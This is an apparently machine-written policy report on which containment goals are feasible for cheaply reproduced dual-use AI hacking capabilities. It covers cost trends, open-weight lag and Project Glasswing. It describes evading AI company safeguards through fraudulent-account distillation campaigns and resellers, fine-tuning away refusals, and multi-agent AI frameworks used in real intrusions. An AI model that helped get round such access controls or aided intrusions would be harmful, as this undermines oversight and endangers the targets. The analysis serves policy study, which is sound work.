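# Which containment goals are feasible for dual-use AI capabilities that are cheap to reproduce

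## What is being contained, and what each containment goal means

A dual-use AI capability is something an AI system can do that helps both legitimate users and attackers. The clearest case so far is finding exploitable flaws in software. Such a flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider crash it, read its data or take over the machine it runs on. An exploit is the code or input that takes advantage of the flaw. Containment policies try to limit who holds such a capability, or how soon and how widely it spreads. Governments and companies use the word "containment" for quite different aims, and a policy can achieve one while completely failing to achieve another.

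In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three examples. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to get from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine.

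An AI model finds software flaws in the same way for an attacker as for a defender. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) explains that the model, given a program and a short instruction, reads the code, proposes places where it might fail, tests them and returns a report with a working exploit. A defender can use the exploit to prove that the flaw is real, and an attacker can use it to break in. When OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026, it said that the model had helped write exploits for 948 vulnerabilities that could give an ordinary user full control of a machine, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities*. OpenAI produced these exploits as test results, but a criminal who had them could use them in attacks. Even publishing a repaired flaw can help attackers as well as defenders, because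 attackers can then target anyone who has not yet installed the repair. Mosk cites earlier research in which attacks on a flaw rose by several orders of magnitude after its disclosure.

### Models, capabilities and uses

An AI model of this kind is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to turn an input into an output. To train the model, a computer runs enormous amounts of text and code through it, compares its predictions with what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly, over and over, until the predictions improve. Running the finished model means loading the file onto chips and passing a request through it. This takes far less computing power than training and doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training that starts from the finished weights. Anyone who has the file can do it, either to improve a skill or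 to remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

A company can keep the file on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, so that it can log requests, block some of them, or close an account. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits such models with decentralising power and enabling safety research, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that others can freely reuse and adapt them. But nobody can recall the weights after release, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses.

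A containment policy can aim at a model, a capability or a harmful use. A model is a file that its owner can guard, delete or lose to theft, while a capability is a property that many models can share. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to hack. According to Mosk, the skill emerged from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, which other developers of coding models also pursue. ExploitBench, a test used by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measures how many attack goals a model can reach against flawed software. Mosk reports scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2, so all three can find and exploit flaws, to different degrees.

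Modest flaw-finding ability is enough against some targets. Otto (2026), in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, recounts how a journalist with no coding experience took six hours and two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress add-on used by more than 40,000 websites. Anyone who proposes to contain "flaw-finding" therefore has to specify the level of ability they mean. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes two kinds of containment target. A frontier target is whatever the most capable systems can do at a given date. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid, and it becomes cheaper to reach once somebody has reached it.

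A harmful use is an act, such as breaking into a hospital's network. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google's threat analysts have seen state-backed hackers and criminal groups adopt AI across their operations, including frameworks in which several AI agents work together. Criminal law can punish such acts without restricting who owns a model. Arms control offers similar choices, which *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre) groups by stage. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts access to the underlying technology. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions forbid making and stockpiling the weapons without restricting the underlying technology, while other agreements cap quantities or regulate only conduct in war. The ban on blinding lasers depends on a weapon's intended purpose, forbidding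 laser weapons designed to blind without limiting a laser's power.

Containing one of these objects does not contain the others. Guarding a file perfectly does not prevent someone from making a second file with the same ability, and a rule against harmful use may work tolerably well even when the capability is widespread.

### The four goals

Containment goals differ in what the policy restricts, where, for how long, and how many unauthorised holders policymakers will tolerate. A holder is anyone who can use the capability, and an unauthorised holder is one the policymakers meant to exclude.

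| Goal | What the policy restricts | Where | For how long | Unauthorised holders tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Any possession of the capability, and the means of quickly regaining it | Worldwide | Permanently | None, and no authorised holders either |
| Local control | Access from outside a boundary | Everywhere beyond a company, a vetted group or a country | As long as the boundary is meant to stand | None, or close to none, beyond the boundary |
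| Lasting suppression | Possession without authorisation | Worldwide | Decades | A low number, fixed in advance |
| Delay | Wide availability | Worldwide | Months or years, with an expected end | Few at first, any number afterwards |

Elimination means that nobody has the capability, including its inventors. Deleting every copy of every capable model would not achieve elimination if a laboratory could train a new one within months.

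Local control allows a capability to exist within a boundary, so a judgment about its feasibility means little unless the boundary is specified. That boundary can change quickly. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order replaced a boundary the company had chosen with one based on nationality.

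Lasting suppression means keeping the number of unauthorised holders low for decades, while accepting that some will exist. How low the number must be depends on how much damage one holder can do. A number that is tolerable for a tool that defaces websites would be too high for one that helps a novice make a pandemic pathogen.

Policymakers who choose delay expect a capability to become widely available and try to postpone that, so that others can use the time (an "adaptation buffer", in Toner's phrase) to prepare. If a given hacking skill is on every laptop in three years, a policy of suppression has failed, but a policy of delay may have done everything its makers promised. People do confuse the two goals. When Toner presses advocates of AI non-proliferation, she often finds that they mean measures such as holding back open releases by a year or two, although their public case sounds like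 one for indefinite restriction. She blames this mismatch for bitter debates, which is understandable because an indefinite regime would need far more intrusive surveillance than a short one.

### The same words in disease control, and Suleyman's "containment"

Public health has an older vocabulary for such goals, and one of its terms clashes with the one above. Walter Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* (1998) sets out five levels of ambition that a workshop of specialists had agreed the year before:

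- Control reduces a disease to a locally acceptable level, and the measures have to continue.
- Elimination of disease brings new cases to zero in a defined area, again with continuing measures.
- Elimination of infections does the same for the infection itself, as many countries have done with measles.
- Eradication brings infections to zero worldwide and for good, so that the measures can stop; smallpox is the example.
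- Extinction means that the agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory.

Elimination of an AI capability, as defined above, is worldwide, whereas elimination of a disease is regional. It is also stricter than eradication, because an eradicated virus may survive in a laboratory freezer, but an eliminated capability cannot survive even in a model on a company's server. The nearest match in Dowdle's scheme is extinction, for which he could give no example. Lasting suppression resembles what he calls control. Local control is the reverse of regional elimination, since it keeps the capability inside a boundary and the territory outside clear. His scheme has no equivalent of delay.

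Specialists also found the terms troublesome. A group of eight, including Dowdle, met in Atlanta in June 1998 and noted that "elimination" and "eradication" are synonyms in many languages. The group's summary, CDC's *Post-Conference Small Group Report*, suggested dropping "elimination" and speaking of degrees of control instead.

"Containment" is a looser term still. In *Containment for AI* (2024), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, uses it for a programme against both the spread of AI and its bad effects. The programme includes regulation, technical safety work, new forms of ownership, treaties and a change of culture in technology companies. He writes that the aim is "not to stop the technology but keep it safe and controlled".

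All four goals appear in this programme. He calls for licensing regimes, which are a tool of local control. He wants to check proliferation over a generation, which suggests lasting suppression. But he also thinks AI will inevitably be everywhere, which is the premise of delay, though he doesn't say how long the delay should last. He wants rogue AI malware and engineered pathogens completely sealed off, and he wants humanity to remain able to say no in the extreme case, a power that elimination would require. Much of the rest concerns harmful use and would make sense even without limits on possession.

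This breadth may be an advantage in a call to action, but it causes trouble in a standard for judging policy, as Suleyman's treatment of nuclear weapons shows. He holds that they "have never been truly contained" because thousands of warheads remain, new states seek them and accidents recur. That is plainly right if the goal is elimination. Someone interested in lasting suppression would instead compare the number of states that have the bomb with a tolerated number, and would give little weight to the size of existing arsenals.

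### Project Glasswing measured against the four goals

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Under Project Glasswing, it provided the model for defensive work only to a group of large US firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic's terms already barred companies under Chinese or Russian control. On 2 June it added roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and on 6 October it let security professionals apply for three tiers of access to its newest models.

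As elimination, the policy fails by design, since Anthropic kept the capability and handed it to others. Nobody at the company claimed otherwise.

Whether containment worked as local control depends on whether what was being contained was the model or the capability. Anthropic's restrictions did limit access to the model. Mosk reports that firms in China and Russia could not obtain it at any point and had to rely on considerably weaker tools. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can decide alone who gets the capability, whichever company has the stronger model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a parallel scheme of vetted access to models for finding unknown flaws and building exploits, and GPT-6 Cyber followed in November.

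Eight months of restricted access cannot establish lasting suppression, and no part of the scheme was designed to achieve it. Anthropic can deny its own customers access, but it cannot control what other developers train or publish. The company expected such capabilities to spread soon.

Delay fits the policy best, and there is evidence that the partners used the time. Mosk used public records of software flaws to compare the firms that had access with Chinese technology firms that did not. The firms with access disclosed about 36 more flaws per firm per month, more than doubling their earlier rate, and took no longer than before to fix flaws that others reported. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' disclosed flaws within a month. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms.

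The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited fell because disclosures increased while the number of exploited flaws stayed the same. This is good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that attacks declined. Mosk also cautions that Anthropic chose the firms, that Chinese disclosure rules differ, and that a published fix does not show that users installed it. In the wider software industry, by contrast, Google figures from October, reported by ITPro, show that monthly disclosures have more than doubled since the start of the year and that the number of exploited flaws has followed a similar path. The delay seems to have helped the firms inside the boundary, but it is harder to say whether it helped anyone else.

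### What feasibility turns on

How feasible each of the four goals is depends on three variables. One is reproduction cost, which is what a new holder must spend to obtain a fixed capability by the cheapest available route. The route might be training a model from scratch, fine-tuning an open-weight model, stealing a file, or distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). The economist Tobias Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models would-be holders as weighing this cost against the capability's value to them. As the cost falls, more of them find it worth paying. The gap then widens between the number who want the capability and the number a control regime will tolerate, so controls can weaken even when the rules do not change.

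The number of independent holders matters more than the number of users. A holder is independent when nobody else can switch the capability off. Glasswing's partners use Mythos Preview through servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners run, so a government can hope to cut off thousands of users of such models with one letter to one company. Cutting off a thousand people who each have a downloaded file would require a thousand separate interventions. Lamberth and Scharre similarly argue that the more widely a weapon has spread among states, the more governments have to agree before a limit is effective.

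Detectability is how easily a controller can notice that somebody is acquiring, holding or using the capability. Dowdle counts practical diagnostic tests among the three main indicators that a disease is eradicable, and Lamberth and Scharre give verification a similar role in arms control. How much there is to detect depends on what is being contained. Training a frontier model occupies a large data centre, a copied file fits on a few storage drives, and an attack may go unnoticed until the victim discovers it. How much a controller needs to detect depends on the goal. Elimination requires finding every holder, while delay can still work if the controller misses many small holders, provided that none of them publishes the weights.

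## How quickly the cost of reproducing a capability falls

Reproduction cost depends on the route a new holder takes. Creating a capability, recreating it, copying it and running it cost very different amounts.

- Creating a capability for the first time means paying for a training run at the frontier, along with the experiments that fail on the way. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite a report that training GPT-4 cost OpenAI up to $100 million.
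- Recreating it independently means training another model to the same level later, with better methods and cheaper chips. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price.
- Copying means duplicating weights that somebody has published, leaked or stolen. It costs only storage and bandwidth.
- Running means paying for chips and electricity whenever the model does a task. Every independent holder bears this cost, including one who got the weights for nothing.

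A policy can raise some of these costs without changing the others. For example, limits on chip sales make a capability more expensive to recreate and run, but not to copy.

### Why the price falls while the leaders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues describe the cost of training a model with a short formula. Money buys compute (computing power), and compute buys performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money invested in a training run. The function f_h turns that money into a number of arithmetic operations and depends on the price and speed of chips. The function f_a turns those operations into performance, p, and depends on the quality of the training methods. Performance is a score that researchers can measure directly, such as how well a model predicts the next word. A capability such as writing exploits appears, sometimes abruptly, once performance passes some threshold.

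The cost of reproducing an AI capability falls as chips and algorithms improve. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar bought in AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, halved every nine months because of better algorithms. The cost of training a model to that accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

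If performance is held fixed, the investment needed to reach it falls, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. If investment is held fixed, performance rises, which they call the performance effect. A simple case shows how the two fit together. Suppose that performance rises by the same amount every time a developer multiplies its spending by ten. This is roughly the pattern that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found across language models. If E stands for the combined efficiency of chips and methods, and k is a constant, then

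p = k × ln(E × i)

If E grows by a factor of g each year, a developer can match last year's performance by spending i/g instead of i, so the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor of g. A developer that keeps its spending constant gains k × ln(g) in performance each year, whatever its budget. The gap between a company spending $100 million and one spending $1 million therefore stays at k × ln(100). The smaller company reaches the larger one's original level after ln(100)/ln(g) years, but by then the larger one is ahead by the same amount.

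The gap between leading and weaker developers can widen or close. Leading companies have raised their spending much faster than anyone else, which increases their lead. But performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further gains have been worth almost nothing since. Something similar could happen with finding software flaws. A model that finds every exploitable flaw in a program can't do any better on that program, so weaker developers could catch up completely.

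The size of the lead matters because a company with a stronger model may be able to defend others against a weaker one, for instance by finding software flaws before attackers do. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable protein model may not easily yield a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. Some biological tools also took little compute to train from the start. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much as GPT-3.

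### Frontier targets and fixed targets

Toner's distinction between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets follows from these two effects. Building the best model in the world takes more compute each year, so the candidates remain few and their data centres remain large. A government can therefore monitor the frontier by watching the same kind of site each year. But to keep a given hacking skill away from criminals, it has to watch smaller and smaller projects as the cost of reproducing that skill falls.

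Toner illustrates the difficulty by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin with enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She concludes that export controls on chips cannot stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but they might limit how many organisations can assemble the hundreds of thousands that a frontier model may require.

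Toner also writes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. She offers no measurements for this. Her claim combines trends in the cost of training models and the cost of running them, which researchers have measured separately.

### Estimates of the yearly fall in training compute

Researchers usually express the fall in cost as a yearly factor. At 3x, each year a developer needs a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability.

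The 3x figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper that Ho also led. The paper starts from an equation that predicts a language model's errors from its number of weights and the amount of training text. It treats algorithmic progress as if it increased both quantities each year, and estimates the rate of increase from published results for 2012 to 2023. The figure covers only pre-training, the long initial run on raw text, and leaves out the later stages of training, which have contributed much of the recent progress.

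This estimate is very uncertain. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x, recalculated with newer data. The article's author, who worked on the original paper, acknowledges that the paper's equation wrongly treats all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given time. One critic has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be up to nine times slower.

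In December 2025, Ho and colleagues used a different approach and estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 6 each year. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. To measure how much capability extra compute adds when methods stay the same, they looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each of which used one training recipe at several sizes. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among frontier models, better methods were adding about 0.297 units a year. Achieving the same yearly gain through compute alone would take exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute.

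Ho and colleagues' range runs from 1x to 50x, mainly because the three model families give different results. The estimate is 4x for LLaMA 2 and 20x for LLaMA 3.1, a difference they could not explain. Their central figure of 6x is rough because this step uses only 12 models. When they looked instead at the models with the most efficient methods at each date, whether or not those models were the most capable, the estimate rose to 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x.

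Both papers try to isolate progress in methods. Containment depends more on how quickly a follower can match an existing capability. This can be faster than progress in methods, because a follower knows that the goal is reachable, may know something about how the leader reached it, and can train on the outputs of the leader's model. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measures this catch-up rate directly. For each of a series of capability levels, it identifies the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, and fits a trend line to those records over time. The median trend is a 16x fall in compute per year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement gives a fall of about 60x.

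The higher figure depends heavily on one extreme estimate. The published slopes run from about 2x a year at one capability level to about 30,000x at another, and leaving out the 30,000x level lowers the weighted average to roughly 25x. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that the result was due mainly to two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which almost anyone could improve on. The author reran the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44x and an unchanged median of 16x, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter still thought the method overstated progress, partly because newer models are more likely to have had training aimed at the tests. For the following year, the author expected the compute needed to reach a given capability level to fall 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x, and the commenter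 expected a similar fall of about 13-fold.

Some other estimates cluster near the lower figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three between 3x and 4x, including a guess of about 4x by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because one of the three concerns the cost of running models, not training them. Estimates also depend on the capability level chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy threshold makes better methods look less important, because early models could have reached it with a little more compute, while a hard threshold makes them look more important.

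Epoch AI's article on the drivers of progress estimates a rate of about 10x a year for all training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. A planning figure of 10x to 20x a year seems reasonable for a follower that can learn from existing models, and 3x is probably too slow.

### From $100 million to $1 million

Suppose a capability costs $100 million in compute when it first appears. The formula above gives the time until a developer can recreate it for $1 million. The last column also includes the historical improvement in chips, which cuts the price of compute by a factor of about 1.4 each year.

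| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Years, better methods alone | Years, with cheaper chips too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 16x | MIRI, median | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 60x | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 | 1.0 |

A further fall to $10,000 would take the same amount of time again if the rate held. Even if methods stopped improving, cheaper chips would bring the price down to $1 million in about 13 years.

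The disagreement among researchers matters a great deal for a policy of delay, because four years is enough time to replace some vulnerable systems and one year often isn't. It matters much less for a policy that has to hold for decades, because the price falls a hundredfold within five years in every row of the table.

These sums cover only compute. Pilz and colleagues point out that training a large model is a hard engineering problem that takes skilled researchers, so a criminal group with $1 million but no such researchers could not train one. A small laboratory with the right staff might be able to train one on the same budget.

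### Free to copy, costly to run

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can copy the model instead of paying to recreate it. On 27 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that anyone may download, modify, fine-tune and run the model under its licence. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At four bits (half a byte) each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes. They fit on an ordinary two-terabyte drive and take a little over three hours to download at one gigabit per second.

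Running the model, however, requires holding its weights in the chips' fast memory. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of it. A standard server with eight of these chips has about 1.1 terabytes, which is too little. *Kimi K3* (2026), a set of instructions for running the model with the widely used program vLLM, specifies two such servers. In *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user describes getting the model to work on that hardware. A gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold about 2% of the weights.

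Moonshot has not published a minimum number of chips, but according to the cloud company Northflank (2026) it recommends 64 or more for commercial use. The number needed depends on how many people use the system at once and how much text each request contains, so an attacker who wants one copy for one purpose needs far fewer than a company with thousands of customers. Most individuals could not buy or rent sixteen data-centre chips, but a state, a company or a well-funded criminal group could. Such groups could use Kimi K3's abilities as soon as it was released. Everyone else has to rely on a hosting service, which can refuse them, or wait for a smaller model with the same abilities.

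The cost of reproducing a capability can fall within months. MIRI's analysis compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart. The older one, Qwen2.5-72B, has 72 billion parameters and needs 36 gigabytes of memory if each parameter is stored in four bits. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30 billion parameters and needs 15 gigabytes, so it would fit on a gaming graphics card that could not hold the older model. The newer model scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to use because it wrote out much more reasoning before each answer.

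This last detail explains why estimates of running costs differ widely. Companies charge by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word, and the price per token has fallen fast. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* cites Epoch AI figures of 9x, 40x and 900x a year for three levels of capability. But if a newer model uses ten times as many tokens to solve a problem, a tenfold drop in the token price leaves the cost of solving it unchanged.

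The cost of a whole task is a better guide to what an attacker would pay. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the cost of running entire tests in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. For a fixed score, the price fell 5x to 10x a year. They attribute about 3x of this to more efficient algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between suppliers. At those rates, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost between $10 and $40 in two years.

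Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of running frontier models has been rising by 3x to 18x a year, because the models are larger and reason at greater length. A dangerous capability may therefore be expensive to use when it first appears, even for someone who has the weights, and become cheap later. How much protection this gives depends on the harm. A fraudster who wants to target a million people needs a low cost per attempt. The running cost may hardly matter to someone who wants to break into one valuable network, since AI models produced working exploits for about $24 each in research cited in a MIRI publication.

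### What could change the trend

Much of the fall in training costs may come from better data, and some of the best data comes from stronger models. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which researchers distilled from a larger language model called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's abilities and needed only 3% of its training compute. Distillation makes an existing ability cheaper to reproduce, but it requires a capable model to learn from. Developers could therefore slow followers by limiting who can collect their models' outputs if most catch-up comes from distillation, but such limits would achieve little if followers mainly benefit from better algorithms.

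Secrecy could have a similar effect. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect secret methods to spread more slowly, through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. Their simple model applies the same efficiency gains to every developer, so it overstates how quickly outsiders catch up with a secretive company.

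Costs may also fall more slowly for smaller projects. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 on a very small training run and by a factor of 26 on a run thirty times larger. If other improvements follow this pattern, developers with small budgets gain less than the average estimates suggest, and the cost of reproducing a capability falls more slowly as it gets lower. But the experiments used so little compute that applying their results to real models means extrapolating across a 100,000-fold difference.

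Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Progress on such tests may overstate progress on practical work, especially if developers train for the tests. The price of a particular hacking skill or of reliable biological advice could fall more slowly than the general rate, or faster if developers concentrate on closely related skills, as they have with coding.

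AI systems that do AI research could make this cost fall faster. Epoch AI's author expects progress to accelerate if that research becomes fully automated, but doubts that the acceleration would be runaway, because many improvements help only in larger training runs. If frontier developers published their weights, a slower trend would not help much, because the wait for a cheap version would depend less on these yearly factors than on the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones.

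## How capabilities reach new holders, and whether open release can be stopped

A new holder can get a capability through retraining, distillation, theft or open release. A single decision to release a model openly gives the capability to everyone who can afford to run it. The other routes mostly add holders one at a time, and each new holder has to spend money or take risks.

### Retraining, theft and distillation

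Retraining is usually the slowest way to acquire a capability, and limits on chip sales can make it slower. Governments have much less control over methods, which a developer can learn from published papers or a rival's former staff.

A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model, without the logging and account bans that its owner applies to customers. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) accuses China of stealing AI capabilities that it cannot build. But theft alone may not spread a capability far, because a state that steals a model has good reason to keep it from others. A criminal, however, might sell or publish it.

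Distillation requires only a customer's access to the stronger model. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, of which MiniMax collected over 13 million, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000.

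The three companies mainly wanted Claude's skill at coding, using software tools and carrying out long tasks. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which is valuable training material. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against criteria, so that it could use the grades to train its own model.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily produce, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and thousands of near-identical prompts. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it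 was still running, but when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic made these attributions itself, from internet addresses and account data, with some corroboration from other companies. None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* went to press. The US government made a similar complaint in a White House memo of April 2026 about industrial-scale distillation, mainly by entities based in China, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP*.

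It is much less clear how much the stolen answers helped. Anthropic says the Chinese developers' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but a count of exchanges cannot establish that. DeepSeek, known for its strong models, accounted for only about 1% of the traffic. Distillation may also transfer some skills better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers this as a possible reason why Moonshot's model is worse at building exploits than its general ability would suggest. A closed model that refuses to write exploits gives a distiller few examples to learn from.

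If that explanation is right, a company's safeguards protect against distillers as well as attackers. But a company that sells access widely can only make distillation more expensive, not prevent it, because it sells its customers the same outputs that a distiller needs.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The lag between the closed frontier and the best open-weight model is how long the leading companies can keep a capability from open release before somebody else publishes an equivalent. Epoch AI estimated that this lag averaged four months in the first five months of 2026. Its researchers combine the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time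 since that date.

Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. When they applied a stricter standard, requiring its central score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

Even six months may understate the gap between open and closed models. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. Closed developers also sometimes keep their strongest models out of public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares the two kinds of test and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The paper also notes that the gap may be overstated in some cases, because testers often run Chinese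 models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade their performance.

General scores could hide a different lag in hacking, which matters more here. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured it directly in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from the company Z.ai and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The institute used two kinds of test:

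- Seventy short tasks cover skills such as finding flaws, exploiting websites and breaking encryption, from novice level to work that calls for ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months before its release, and V4-Pro matched one from five months before.
- A simulated corporate network requires a chain of 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model that came out just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even then.

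AISI summarises these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. That range understates V4-Pro's lag on the simulated network. The network had no active defenders, so the test is better for comparing models than for predicting how they would fare against a well-guarded company.

Two other measurements give similar results. In a study of 291 tasks, reported by The Decoder, Lyptus Research estimated how long a hacking task models can complete, measured by the time a human would need, and found open models about 5.7 months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the other, an October 2026 finding based on a separate index of cyber tests.

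| Measured by | Test | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many general tests | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter standard |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months (GLM-5.2), 5 months (V4-Pro) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated corporate network | Just under 7 months (GLM-5.2), over 7 months (V4-Pro) |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Length of hacking task | 5.7 months |
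| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Index of cyber tests | 6 to 7 months (GLM-5.3) |

The October figure is higher than AISI's for short tasks, but the tests differ, so this does not mean the lag has grown. It could still grow. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but still significantly weaker than the strongest American models. The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together and found it stronger than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 failed at the hardest levels of ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws from the Chrome browser.

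The lag ends when somebody publishes the weights, but running the model may still require a rack of expensive chips. Epoch AI researchers reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Their finding supports Toner's claim about gaming laptops and suggests that her estimate of a couple of years was, if anything, too long.

### What attackers do with models behind the frontier

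Attackers do not need the best model. In October 2026, CrowdStrike reported that a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda had used a DeepSeek model against more than 200 organisations in under a fortnight. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, the group ran the model inside ARTEX, a freely available program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several AI agents. A human operator directed the agents in Mandarin. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* lists foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and US defence and semiconductor firms among the targets.

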